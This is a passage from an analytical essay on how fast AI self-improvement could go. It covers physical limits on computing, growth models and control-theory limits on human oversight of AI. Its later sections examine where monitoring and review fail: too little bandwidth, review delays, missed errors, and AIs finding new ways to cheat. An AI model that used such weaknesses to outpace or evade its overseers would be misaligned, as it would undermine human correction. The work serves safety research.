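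Cannell replied that the claim was always about conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed to say so more carefully. The claim is more plausible in this narrower form. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could eventually reach 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, only about six times the central estimate for the brain. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they fit Cannell's conclusion about engineering even though the physics behind it seems wrong.

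A participant in the debate said the limit hardly matters because "you just make more GPUs" (the chips that run most AI). Cannell answered that this takes time and money, and that Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best chips a year. By this point they were arguing about how fast the industry could grow.

### Estimates of the room left

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a chip could spend on its two largest uses, switching transistors and charging wires, and added the two together. The total leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency over the H100. This is a median estimate, and values five times higher or lower would not be surprising. It also assumes that chips keep working much as they did in 2023, with no reversible or analogue computing.

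Davidson and colleagues at Forethought consider this estimate alongside others. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts cutting the computing that software needs to a tenth as equivalent to having ten times as many chips.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10<sup>13</sup> | Learning from less computing, first matching the brain and then beating it |
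| Chip technology | 10<sup>2</sup>, or 10<sup>6</sup> with new kinds of chip | Ho and colleagues' estimate, then Landauer's limit |
| Chip production, on Earth | 10<sup>5</sup> | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production, in space | a further 10<sup>9</sup> | Solar panels capture all of the sun's output |

The first three rows multiply to 10<sup>24</sup> if chips get close to Landauer's limit, and using the sun's full output raises this to 10<sup>33</sup>. Davidson and colleagues call their work a "rough research note", and some rows deserve more trust than others.

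The chip row is calculated from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule. At 10 erasures per operation, that is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, while chips in early 2025 performed about 10<sup>13</sup> per joule. The production row is based mostly on how much sunlight is available.

The estimate for software is the largest and has the least support. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and they expected training GPT-6, then a future model, to take 10<sup>29</sup>. If each operation is equally useful in both, software could improve 100,000-fold by learning as efficiently as people do. The other eight orders of magnitude are the midpoint of a guess, between 4 and 12, about how far better data and methods could beat the brain. Even if the guess is right, it applies to the computation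 needed to train a model and doesn't directly show how fast the trained model would run.

Some writers quote far larger numbers from fundamental physics. Hans-Joachim Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. Lloyd notes that critics found mistakes in Bremermann's use of quantum mechanics. He starts instead from a later theorem about how quickly a quantum system with a given energy can change from one distinct state to another. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram computer, with *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, the limit is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

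That is more than 10<sup>35</sup> times what an H100 does. To reach it, the computer would have to turn its entire mass into usable energy, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases, and control all of it. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever attain these limits. The limits rule out infinite computing power, which some simple models of self-improvement predict, but they are much too high to constrain any real machine.

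### Moving data and the speed of light

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, but chips use much of their energy moving it. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, one 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation.

A chip can reduce data movement by using each number many times after fetching it. A model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are the same for every copy, so a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to the work of hundreds of copies. When a single copy runs as fast as possible, the same fetches serve only that copy, so each unit of work requires more data movement.

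In an extreme example from Cannell, a 2021 chip could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. An operator would need about 1,000 chips to store one network, and could then run 1,000 copies on them. Just reading the connections from memory 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use by storing each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it.

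Distance also costs time, which no amount of money can buy back. At the H100's clock rate, light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres between ticks. Compared with nerves, however, this is very generous. A fast nerve signal takes 1 millisecond to cross a brain 10 centimetres wide. In the same time, light in glass fibre goes

200,000 km/s × 0.001 s = 200 km.

A cluster of computers 200 kilometres across could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can send one across itself, if the equipment along the way added no delay.

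A faster mind would need a smaller machine to keep the share of time it spends waiting for signals the same. At 1,000 times the brain's speed, the cluster could be 200 metres across, the size of a large data centre. At 10,000 times, the speed Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, it could be only 20 metres across. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, that smaller cluster would have to hold 10,000 H100s, drawing 7 megawatts. Cooling it would be hard, but it would violate neither Landauer's limit nor the speed of light.

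Present chips would fail because of their own delays rather than the speed of light. The A100 in Erdil's calculation needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, which is 45 times as long as light takes to cross 20 metres of fibre. Engineers could in principle shorten the chip's delay a great deal before light became the main obstacle.

Clusters that span a continent cannot work as a single fast AI, because a signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres by fibre. They can still run huge numbers of separate copies of an AI, which only need to exchange information occasionally.

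### How copies share what they learn

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that the ability of identical digital copies to share what they learn matters more than the energy this uses. Each copy can study different data and work out how its own weights should change. The copies then average these changes, so each gains something of what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge by talking or writing, and the learner has to rebuild it in a brain with different connections.

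In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share weight changes. One person would need more than 800 years to say as much at 39 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister list for speech. The coaxial cable in spxtr's example could carry it in about six seconds. The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because a trillion bits of weight changes may contain far less than a trillion bits of new knowledge. But even if only one bit in a million were useful, the useful bits would still take seven hours to say.

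Hinton also thinks that digital AI's high energy use is linked to its ability to share knowledge between copies. Digital chips use a lot of power to make every copy behave identically. Analogue hardware could use much less by exploiting the quirks of each device, as the brain does, but then the knowledge would work only on that device and would be lost with it. A successor would have to learn by imitating the old machine's answers, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Companies that switched to analogue chips to save energy might therefore lose the direct copying of knowledge that makes AI hard to keep up with.

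### A distant ceiling and the speed of approach

The Headroom premise holds. It is strongest for volume, because people could run many more copies even if chips never improved again. According to Davidson and colleagues, AI chips used only 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. Serial speed can also grow, but only on hardware that keeps data close to where it is used, which costs much more per copy.

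We can't tell from these limits how soon anyone will get near them. According to Ho and colleagues, the energy efficiency of graphics chips had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, their 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023, and a ceiling twice as high would add less than three years. Davidson and colleagues warn that progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit. AI might shorten those 21 years by doing the research, but new chips would still need factories and power stations.

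## Models of how fast self-improvement can go

How soon AI gets near those limits depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. The simplest models of self-improvement put this into one equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *a* × *I*<sup>*p*</sup>

In the equation d*I*/d*t* = *aI*ᵖ, *I* is the AI's capability and d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it grows. *a* sets the general pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly the AI's capability affects its rate of improvement. When the AI becomes twice as capable, it improves four times as fast if *p* is 2, twice as fast if *p* is 1, and only about 1.4 times as fast if *p* is 0.5.

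### Three kinds of growth

Each doubling of capability is twice as big a step as the one before, so the outcome depends on whether the AI speeds up enough to keep pace with the growing steps. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and *a* is 0.5 per year. With *p* at 2, the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the next three months. However many doublings there are, they all fit into

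1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

so capability passes every finite level before the two years are up. With *p* at 1, every doubling takes about 17 months, which is exponential growth, like compound interest. With *p* at 0.5, the first doubling takes 20 months, the second 28 and the third 40.

| Time | Capability, *p* = 0.5 | Capability, *p* = 1 | Capability, *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
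| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.9 years | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 years | 12.25 | 148 | – |

After a year the three are still close together, and anyone with a rough measure of capability would struggle to tell them apart.

The exponent *p* also depends on how capability is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, which makes *p* zero. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and using those odds as the measure makes *p* one.

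Probably nobody in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use the equation with *p* above 1 mean that it could describe growth for a while, perhaps over a huge range of capability, before other factors dominate.

### Rounds of improvement take time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies work in rounds, training a model and then using it to develop the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each gain. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

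A finite number can still be very large. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level, the equivalent of *p* = 2. The levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each round takes six months, these five rounds take two and a half years.

True runaway growth requires the time each round of improvement takes to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AIs do the research that doubles computer speeds, so each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast and halves the wait for the next. But the wait cannot keep halving forever, because designing and making a new chip takes some minimum time.

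Some parts of AI development take much longer to improve than others. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades to design, while a better training method takes months. An AI could redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Gains from the faster kinds of improvement probably run out quickly if nothing else changes, since a better scaffold can improve the same model's performance only to a limited extent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

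Faster research may cause problems for oversight even without runaway growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and a safety board that met every three months would have two and a half years' worth of changes to consider at each meeting.

### Limits from power, cooling and bandwidth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, add the limits of a data centre to the growth equation. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, 90% of which survives conversion and distribution, and its cooling plant removes four watts of heat for every watt it uses. The chips then get

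100 × 0.9 × 4/5 = 72 megawatts.

Under Landauer's limit, a site's power supply sets a maximum number of bits it can erase per second. Memory speed and the speed of the links into the site set two more limits, and the lowest of the three determines how fast the site can compute. If the links can carry only half the data the chips could use, adding power will not speed up the computation.

Jafari and colleagues then prove that such ceilings rule out runaway growth, provided that a more capable AI doesn't get too much more improvement out of the same hardware. In their model, the rate of improvement is at most the ceiling multiplied by a factor that depends on capability. The proof works if this factor grows roughly in proportion to capability, or more slowly. If it grows as the square of capability, runaway growth is still possible in the model, even in a data centre with a fixed power supply.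 To tell whether a limit on electricity rules out runaway growth, we therefore need to know how much more improvement a more capable AI gets from the same electricity.

They propose that companies estimate *p* from their own records of capability, power and bandwidth, but they give no estimate for any real system. Under their formula, a company would need about 620 independent measurements to have an 80% chance of telling a *p* of 1.1 from a *p* of 1, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. No company has released nearly that many major models. The figure assumes that the growth rates scatter as widely as the capability levels, both on a logarithmic scale.

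### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

*R* = recursive gain × share that gets through ÷ frontier hardness

The recursive gain is how much a small step in AI capability raises the productivity of later research. Some of this gain is lost because people have to evaluate the AI's ideas and build them into the next model. Frontier hardness is how much more difficult research becomes after the same step. If a step makes research 6% more productive and 4% harder, *R*, the ratio of the two, is 1.5, and each improvement leads to a larger one. If only half of the gain gets through, *R* is 0.75 and successive improvements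 shrink, though people and chips can still drive fast progress. Slow human review can cause some of this loss, so in this model an oversight bottleneck can by itself keep *R* below 1.

The delay before a gain leads to better research doesn't affect whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast self-improvement can go. However many chips and researchers a company adds, a small lead can grow at most *R*-fold in each cycle. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

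*R* can also be above 1 for an industry even if it is below 1 for each company alone. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances. Their combined *R* is 1.1, which neither would discover by examining only its own research.

To see how such a process might unfold, Burtsev simulates it with these values:

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
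|---|---|---|
| Time to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without feedback | 24 years from 2026 | Surveys of experts |
| Delay before gains return | 6 months | Chosen as plausible |
| Recursive gain | 0.5 to 15 on the model's scale | Assumed |
| Frontier hardness | Rises steeply near a fixed limit | Assumed |
| Extra computing power for superintelligence | 100 times as much as for AGI | Assumed |
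| Growth of physical capacity | About 28% a year | Assumed |

None of these is a direct measurement. Even the first is a doubtful baseline "without feedback", because the experts may already have accounted for AI's help with the research when they gave their dates.

In the simulation, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with a recursive gain of 3, and five months with a gain of 15. In every case *R* eventually falls well below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder, but a new kind of AI could make new improvements possible and start another burst of progress.

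These figures assume that there are always enough chips and power. Burtsev separately tests what happens when there aren't, using the 12-year scenario and computing capacity that grows 28% a year. If the world has eight times the capacity AGI needs when AGI arrives, capacity has to grow another 12.5-fold for superintelligence. That takes about 10 years, so it causes no delay. If the world has only twice what AGI needs, capacity has to grow 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years and delays superintelligence. By the same arithmetic, the five-month scenario would take about 10 years even if the world started with eight times the capacity AGI needs.

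That would give overseers much more time, but the result follows directly from the assumed values. Growth of 28% a year is about what Ho and colleagues' trend in energy efficiency would provide with no additional chips or electricity. Better software could also reduce the hundredfold requirement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and improving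 it would require data that AI companies mostly keep private, such as the share of technical advances that come from AI.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs both computing power to run experiments and people or AIs to think of them. If the two are substitutes, a million AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If they are complements, like drivers and lorries, the extra researchers would mostly wait for the same chips.

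In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily labour and computing can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. They estimate that the companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing. Any figure above 1% counts as substitution, so on this evidence AI labour could replace a good deal of computing.

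Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation for experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. These experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because the models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. The estimate fell to about zero, which means that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, and adding researchers alone would achieve nothing. In that case, AI could set off an explosion through software alone only if a fixed team of human researchers could do so too, which they find implausible.

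The data don't show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

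The speed of self-improvement probably depends mainly on how much small experiments can reveal about large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives reliable results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. But this helps only once. To keep computing power from limiting progress again, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones, and nobody knows whether they can.

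Many models that allow an intelligence explosion leave out the possibility that experiments are the bottleneck. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which the number of AI researchers equals the available chips multiplied by the software's efficiency. Doubling the efficiency doubles the researchers on the same chips, and growth runs away if this outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds tasks that only people can do, which become fewer as AI grows more capable, but it expressly excludes shortages of computing for experiments and training. Such models show that AI labour might be enough for an explosion if experiments are not the bottleneck, but Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether they are.

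### Factories, robots and ideas in sequence

More thinking can improve the designs and building schedules of chip factories and power stations, but physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set still take time. These delays limit how fast the total number of chips can grow, but they don't prevent improvements to the software that runs on existing chips.

Physical experiments add other delays. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from their own attempts. A coding agent can test a thousand versions of a program simultaneously and throw away the bad ones. A robot arm has to try each grasp, and someone or something has to put the object back. The gripper also wears out, and if an object breaks, restoring the old software won't mend it. Luo and colleagues found robots that improved how they learn, but no physical study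 that had shown a gain from recursion itself. These delays matter a lot for an AI that needs to design drugs or machines, but much less for one that improves language models, whose experiments all run on computers.

Some ideas also depend on earlier ones. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding processors cannot make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Liang argues that new insights form such a sequence because each breakthrough builds on the last. A million copies of an AI could do the routine work in parallel, but they could not reach an insight before the one it depends on.

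If this is right, AI gains less from running huge numbers of copies, which is otherwise its best-established advantage. The argument doesn't apply to serial speed. Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's sequence of insights in under four days.

Another weakness of the model as a guide to the future is its assumption that a fixed share of decisions always needs a person. Liang acknowledges that this assumption leads directly to the model's conclusion that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. The studies Liang cites to support the assumption mostly tested coding tools from 2025, which are now well out of date. An AI that learned during a task, or could check its own novel work, would need people for a shrinking share of decisions.

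### Hardware, data and organisations

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues more generally that slow steps will limit how fast self-improvement can go. It starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while a smarter system puts in more effort, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear.

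To argue that recalcitrance does rise, Benthall considers prediction, which any intelligent system needs. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no way to find them without evidence.
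- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Rewriting its own code can therefore improve the system only up to a point, after which it needs faster hardware and more data. Benthall describes the argument as "not decisive", and its main gap is that it doesn't estimate how far today's systems are from the limit of perfect calculation. They may be very far from it, in which case software could improve enormously before hardware and data became the constraints. For AI research, much of the necessary data also comes from experiments on computers, so Whitfill and Wu's work is also relevant here.

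The computer scientist Toby Walsh had made a similar objection about diminishing returns. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … This is true, but the series grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, or 237 years at one improvement a week. Shrinking gains can produce an explosion only if the rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough to compensate.

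In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and courts, which have to change how they work before AI can change much for them. But an AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones has far fewer people to persuade, so it could improve its models quickly while the rest of society, including the regulators meant to oversee the company, adapts at the usual speed.

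### When a slow step helps overseers

A delay helps oversight only if it comes when overseers can use it. If training a new model takes three months, reviewers can spend that time checking the code and data that went into it and testing unfinished versions. But they can't test the finished model until training ends, and if the company puts it to work on its successor the same day, they have no time to run this most important test before the model is used. Waiting a month between training and use would help reviewers more than a year-long delay in getting chips.

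Software can also change a great deal while hardware stays the same. If new chips arrive every two years and each round of software improvement takes a week, there are about 104 rounds between chip generations. A gain of 3% per round would look harmless to anyone reviewing a single round, but after 104 rounds the system would be about 22 times as capable. The gains might run out long before then, but overseers who relied on the chip shortage to limit progress would find out only afterwards whether they had.

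Taken literally, the Loop premise is false. Training models, running experiments and building chip factories all take time, and some of these steps will slow at least part of the process. But the argument about oversight depends only on a weaker version, that AI research can move faster than humans can review it for long stretches between the slow steps. This is plausible, and neither Whitfill and Wu's data nor Cunningham and colleagues' estimate rules it out.

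The models are most useful for identifying what to measure: the length of each round of self-improvement, the share of gains that reach the next AI model, and how quickly research gets harder. Rising test scores are a poor substitute, even when they accelerate, as the evaluator METR has reported, because more money and chips can produce the same curve. The models can't predict whether runaway growth will happen, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability that no AI has reached. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes for this reason that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude runaway growth.

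## What control theory demands of a slow overseer

A safety board that meets every three months can do its job if little goes badly wrong between meetings. Control theory can quantify this by giving the minimum information a controller needs to keep control and the longest delay it can tolerate.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of three steps. The controller senses what is happening, decides what to do, and intervenes. It then senses again to find out what the intervention did. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. A person overseeing an AI reads its logs, judges the work, and approves, corrects or stops it.

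One faulty step is enough to make a control loop fail. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her. Its sensors gave it time to react, but its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

### Ashby's law as a game

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published a law about how many responses a controller needs. It can be illustrated with a game in which a householder tries to keep a room at 20°C. The weather determines the row of the table below. The householder sees which row it is and picks a column, and the number where the row and column meet is the temperature of the room.

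| Weather | Heating off | Heating low |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 25 |
| Cool | 15 | 20 |
| Cold | 10 | 15 |
| Freezing | 5 | 10 |

The householder can win in mild and cool weather but not in the other two kinds. Skill makes no difference, because 20 appears only once in each column. With two more, stronger heater settings that added 10 and 15 degrees, the householder could win in all four.

Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and the rule the "law of requisite variety". If no column contains the same result twice, a player with *r* responses to *d* disturbances must accept at least *d* ÷ *r* different results, which here is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The weather has two bits of variety and the heater has one, so at least one bit of the weather's variety reaches the room.

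A large group of AI agents can act in far more ways than a person can respond to. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They argue that every extra agent, tool and permission multiplies the variety of the agents' behaviour, while the variety of a person's responses stays fixed.

Telukunta and colleagues rightly start with behaviour "requiring regulation", but the quantity that multiplies in their argument includes behaviour of every kind. Ashby's law covers only disturbances that affect the goal. If a thousand agents each choose one of ten names for a file, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations, and the overseer doesn't need a response to any of them.

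Their formula for the law doesn't support the conclusion either. It requires the overseer's variety to be at least as large as the agents' variety minus the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the overseer's actions are known. That difference measures how much the overseer's actions and the agents' actions reveal about each other, and it can never exceed the overseer's variety. Every overseer therefore meets the condition, even one who does nothing.

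*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the law more strictly still, saying that complete control requires a controller with at least as much variety as its whole environment. That may be right, but heating a house doesn't require complete control of the air in it. A thermostat works with only two responses, even though the air has more possible states than anyone could count, because the householder cares only about the temperature.

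*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law more cautiously. On its account, a controller can regulate a legal requirement only if someone can measure it and the measurement leads to a decision and an intervention. It argues that a single audit cannot be the only oversight of agents that keep producing new behaviour, and calls this argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

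The rule about columns often fails too, and this helps the overseer. Stopping the agents halts the work, and the result is much the same whatever they were doing. If the overseer can accept that result, this one response deals with any number of disturbances.

The overseer still has to know when to stop the agents. The answer is one bit, yes or no, but finding it may mean reading thousands of pages. Ashby's law doesn't account for that work, and the householder in the game sees the weather without effort. The work of finding the answer is a better reason to doubt unaided oversight than the number of things agents can do.

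### Multiplying the overseer

Telukunta and colleagues propose a second condition, which an overseer can actually fail. Human variety multiplied by the gain from tools must at least equal the agents' variety at the busiest moment. The gain comes from software that sorts alerts, summarises behaviour and sends people only the exceptions.

In one hypothetical incident, an agent mistakes a harmless login for one made with a stolen password and records this conclusion in memory it shares with other agents. Those agents act on it and start locking accounts, and people receive thousands of plausible alerts. Software that traced the alerts to their common cause would leave people with one problem to solve.

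Better deployment tools can make oversight harder by making it easy to add agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might interact, while a thousand form 499,500. If enough of those interactions need attention, a company that automates deployment without improving its oversight tools will eventually fail to meet the condition.

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about capability. In its model, the resources needed to oversee a system adequately have an upper limit proportional to log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *M*), where *M* is the number of kinds of task the system does. Going from a thousand kinds of task to a million doubles the limit, but making the system better at the original thousand doesn't raise it. If this is right, companies can keep oversight manageable by restricting the range of tasks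 each AI does.

Li and Lu say their result may not hold if they have the wrong formula for how varied a system's behaviour is. A more capable AI might find new ways to do the same task, including new ways to cheat. Li and Lu also require the check to be quick, able to tell different behaviours apart, and independent of the system's own interests. In their model, oversight that falls short decays at an increasing rate, and rebuilding it takes much more effort than maintaining it would have.

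### One bit for every doubling

A controller also has to respond often enough. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat reading the temperature once a year would be useless, however powerful the boiler. In 2014 the Swiss air force worked only office hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

How often is enough depends on what errors do when nobody corrects them. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the middle after a push. A broom balanced on a palm tips further and further, and the further it tips, the faster it falls. Engineers call the marble stable and the broom unstable. In the simplest unstable system, which is linear, a deviation grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the growth rate is *a* per second, the deviation doubles every

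ln 2 ÷ *a* = 0.693 ÷ *a* seconds.

The data-rate theorem gives the least information that can hold such a system steady. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the version for a noise-free linear system. It adds up the logarithms of the factors by which the system's unstable parts grow in each step. A deviation with growth rate *a* grows by a factor of e<sup>*a*</sup> in a second, and the base-2 logarithm of that is *a* ÷ ln 2. With several independent deviations, the feedback must therefore carry more than

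(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub> + …) ÷ ln 2 bits a second.

Each term is the number of times that deviation doubles in a second, so the theorem requires slightly more than one bit per doubling. Suppose a controller knows that a deviation lies somewhere in a range one metre wide. After the deviation doubles, the range is two metres wide. One bit tells the controller which half the deviation is in, and this brings the range back to one metre. With less information, the range keeps growing.

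By Zheng and Meister's estimate, people handle about 10 bits a second in conscious tasks. In principle that is enough to stabilise one deviation that doubles just under ten times a second. If deviations double only once a day, a person who works eight hours has

10 × 28,800 seconds = 288,000 bits

to spend each day, which is enough for almost 288,000 of them. On this measure, people have bandwidth to spare for overseeing anything that changes over days or weeks.

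The theorem assumes, however, that the sender already knows the state of the system and chooses the most useful bits to send. Someone balancing a broom can see which way it is tipping. With an AI, someone or something first has to read its output to decide which bit to send. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the Delegation premise, because a person could steer the system with very few bits if a trustworthy tool could find them.

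Mistakes in the feedback make control even harder. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that if there is always some chance that messages arrive garbled, large deviations can be far more common than in a bell curve. The deviation grows each time a message fails, so a rare run of failures makes it very large.

Suppose a reviewer checks an AI's work each time a deviation doubles in size, and each check has an independent chance of missing the problem. After ten misses in a row, the deviation is 1,024 times its original size. The chance of ten straight misses is 1 in 1,024 if the reviewer misses half the time, and 1 in 10 billion if the reviewer misses one time in ten. Real misses are probably not independent, because a reviewer who didn't understand a problem yesterday may not understand it today. This makes long runs of misses more likely.

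### How much delay an overseer can afford

The data-rate theorem concerns the amount of information and leaves out its age. Suppose that a deviation *x* grows at rate *a*, and the overseer pushes back in proportion to its size, but acts on a reading that is *T* old:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*(now) − *k* × *x*(*T* ago)

Here *k* is the strength of the push. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the push is too weak to stop the growth. If *k* is too large, the overseer keeps correcting a deviation that has already gone, which creates a new one in the opposite direction. People do this in a shower that responds slowly to the tap, and end up alternately scalded and frozen. The longer the delay, the narrower the range of strengths that work, and when *aT* reaches 1 there are none left. Since *a* is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, the delay must be shorter than

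1 ÷ 0.693 = 1.44 doubling times.

An overseer can do better by keeping track of its past corrections and using a model to calculate the current deviation. With a perfect model, this works for any delay. But a new disturbance still grows unopposed until the overseer learns of it and the correction takes effect. No strategy can stop it from growing to 2<sup>*T* ÷ doubling time</sup> times its original size by then.

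The table shows how much a new error grows during reviews of different lengths. The first doubling time comes from METR, which estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Longest delay for simple correction | Growth during a one-day review | Growth during a one-week review | Growth during a one-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.2 months | 1.006 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
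| One week | 10 days | 1.1 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| One day | 35 hours | 2 times | 128 times | a billion times |

An error that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only about a fifth during a month-long review, but if it doubled every day, a week-long review by the same overseers would be far too slow.

These figures are only an illustration, because they track capability, while an overseer usually tries to limit the difference between what the system does and what people want it to do. That difference might grow faster than capability if each successor exaggerates its predecessor's faults, or it might shrink while capability rises quickly. Nobody has shown that the difference has a doubling time, or measured one.

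Jafari and colleagues treat capability as the quantity to control, using power caps, throughput limits and tests that a system must pass before it can continue. These controls slow growth, so they help even if the overseers get no faster. A month-long review needs a doubling time of more than 21 days, whether growth is naturally that slow or a power cap has slowed it.

The delay in these calculations includes the wait for a review to begin. If a board meets once a month and takes a week to act, an error that appears just after a meeting can go uncorrected for five weeks.

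*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that each form of oversight has its own delay and shows people different information. Someone who approves an overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. If the system asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

### People, pencils and an unstable aircraft

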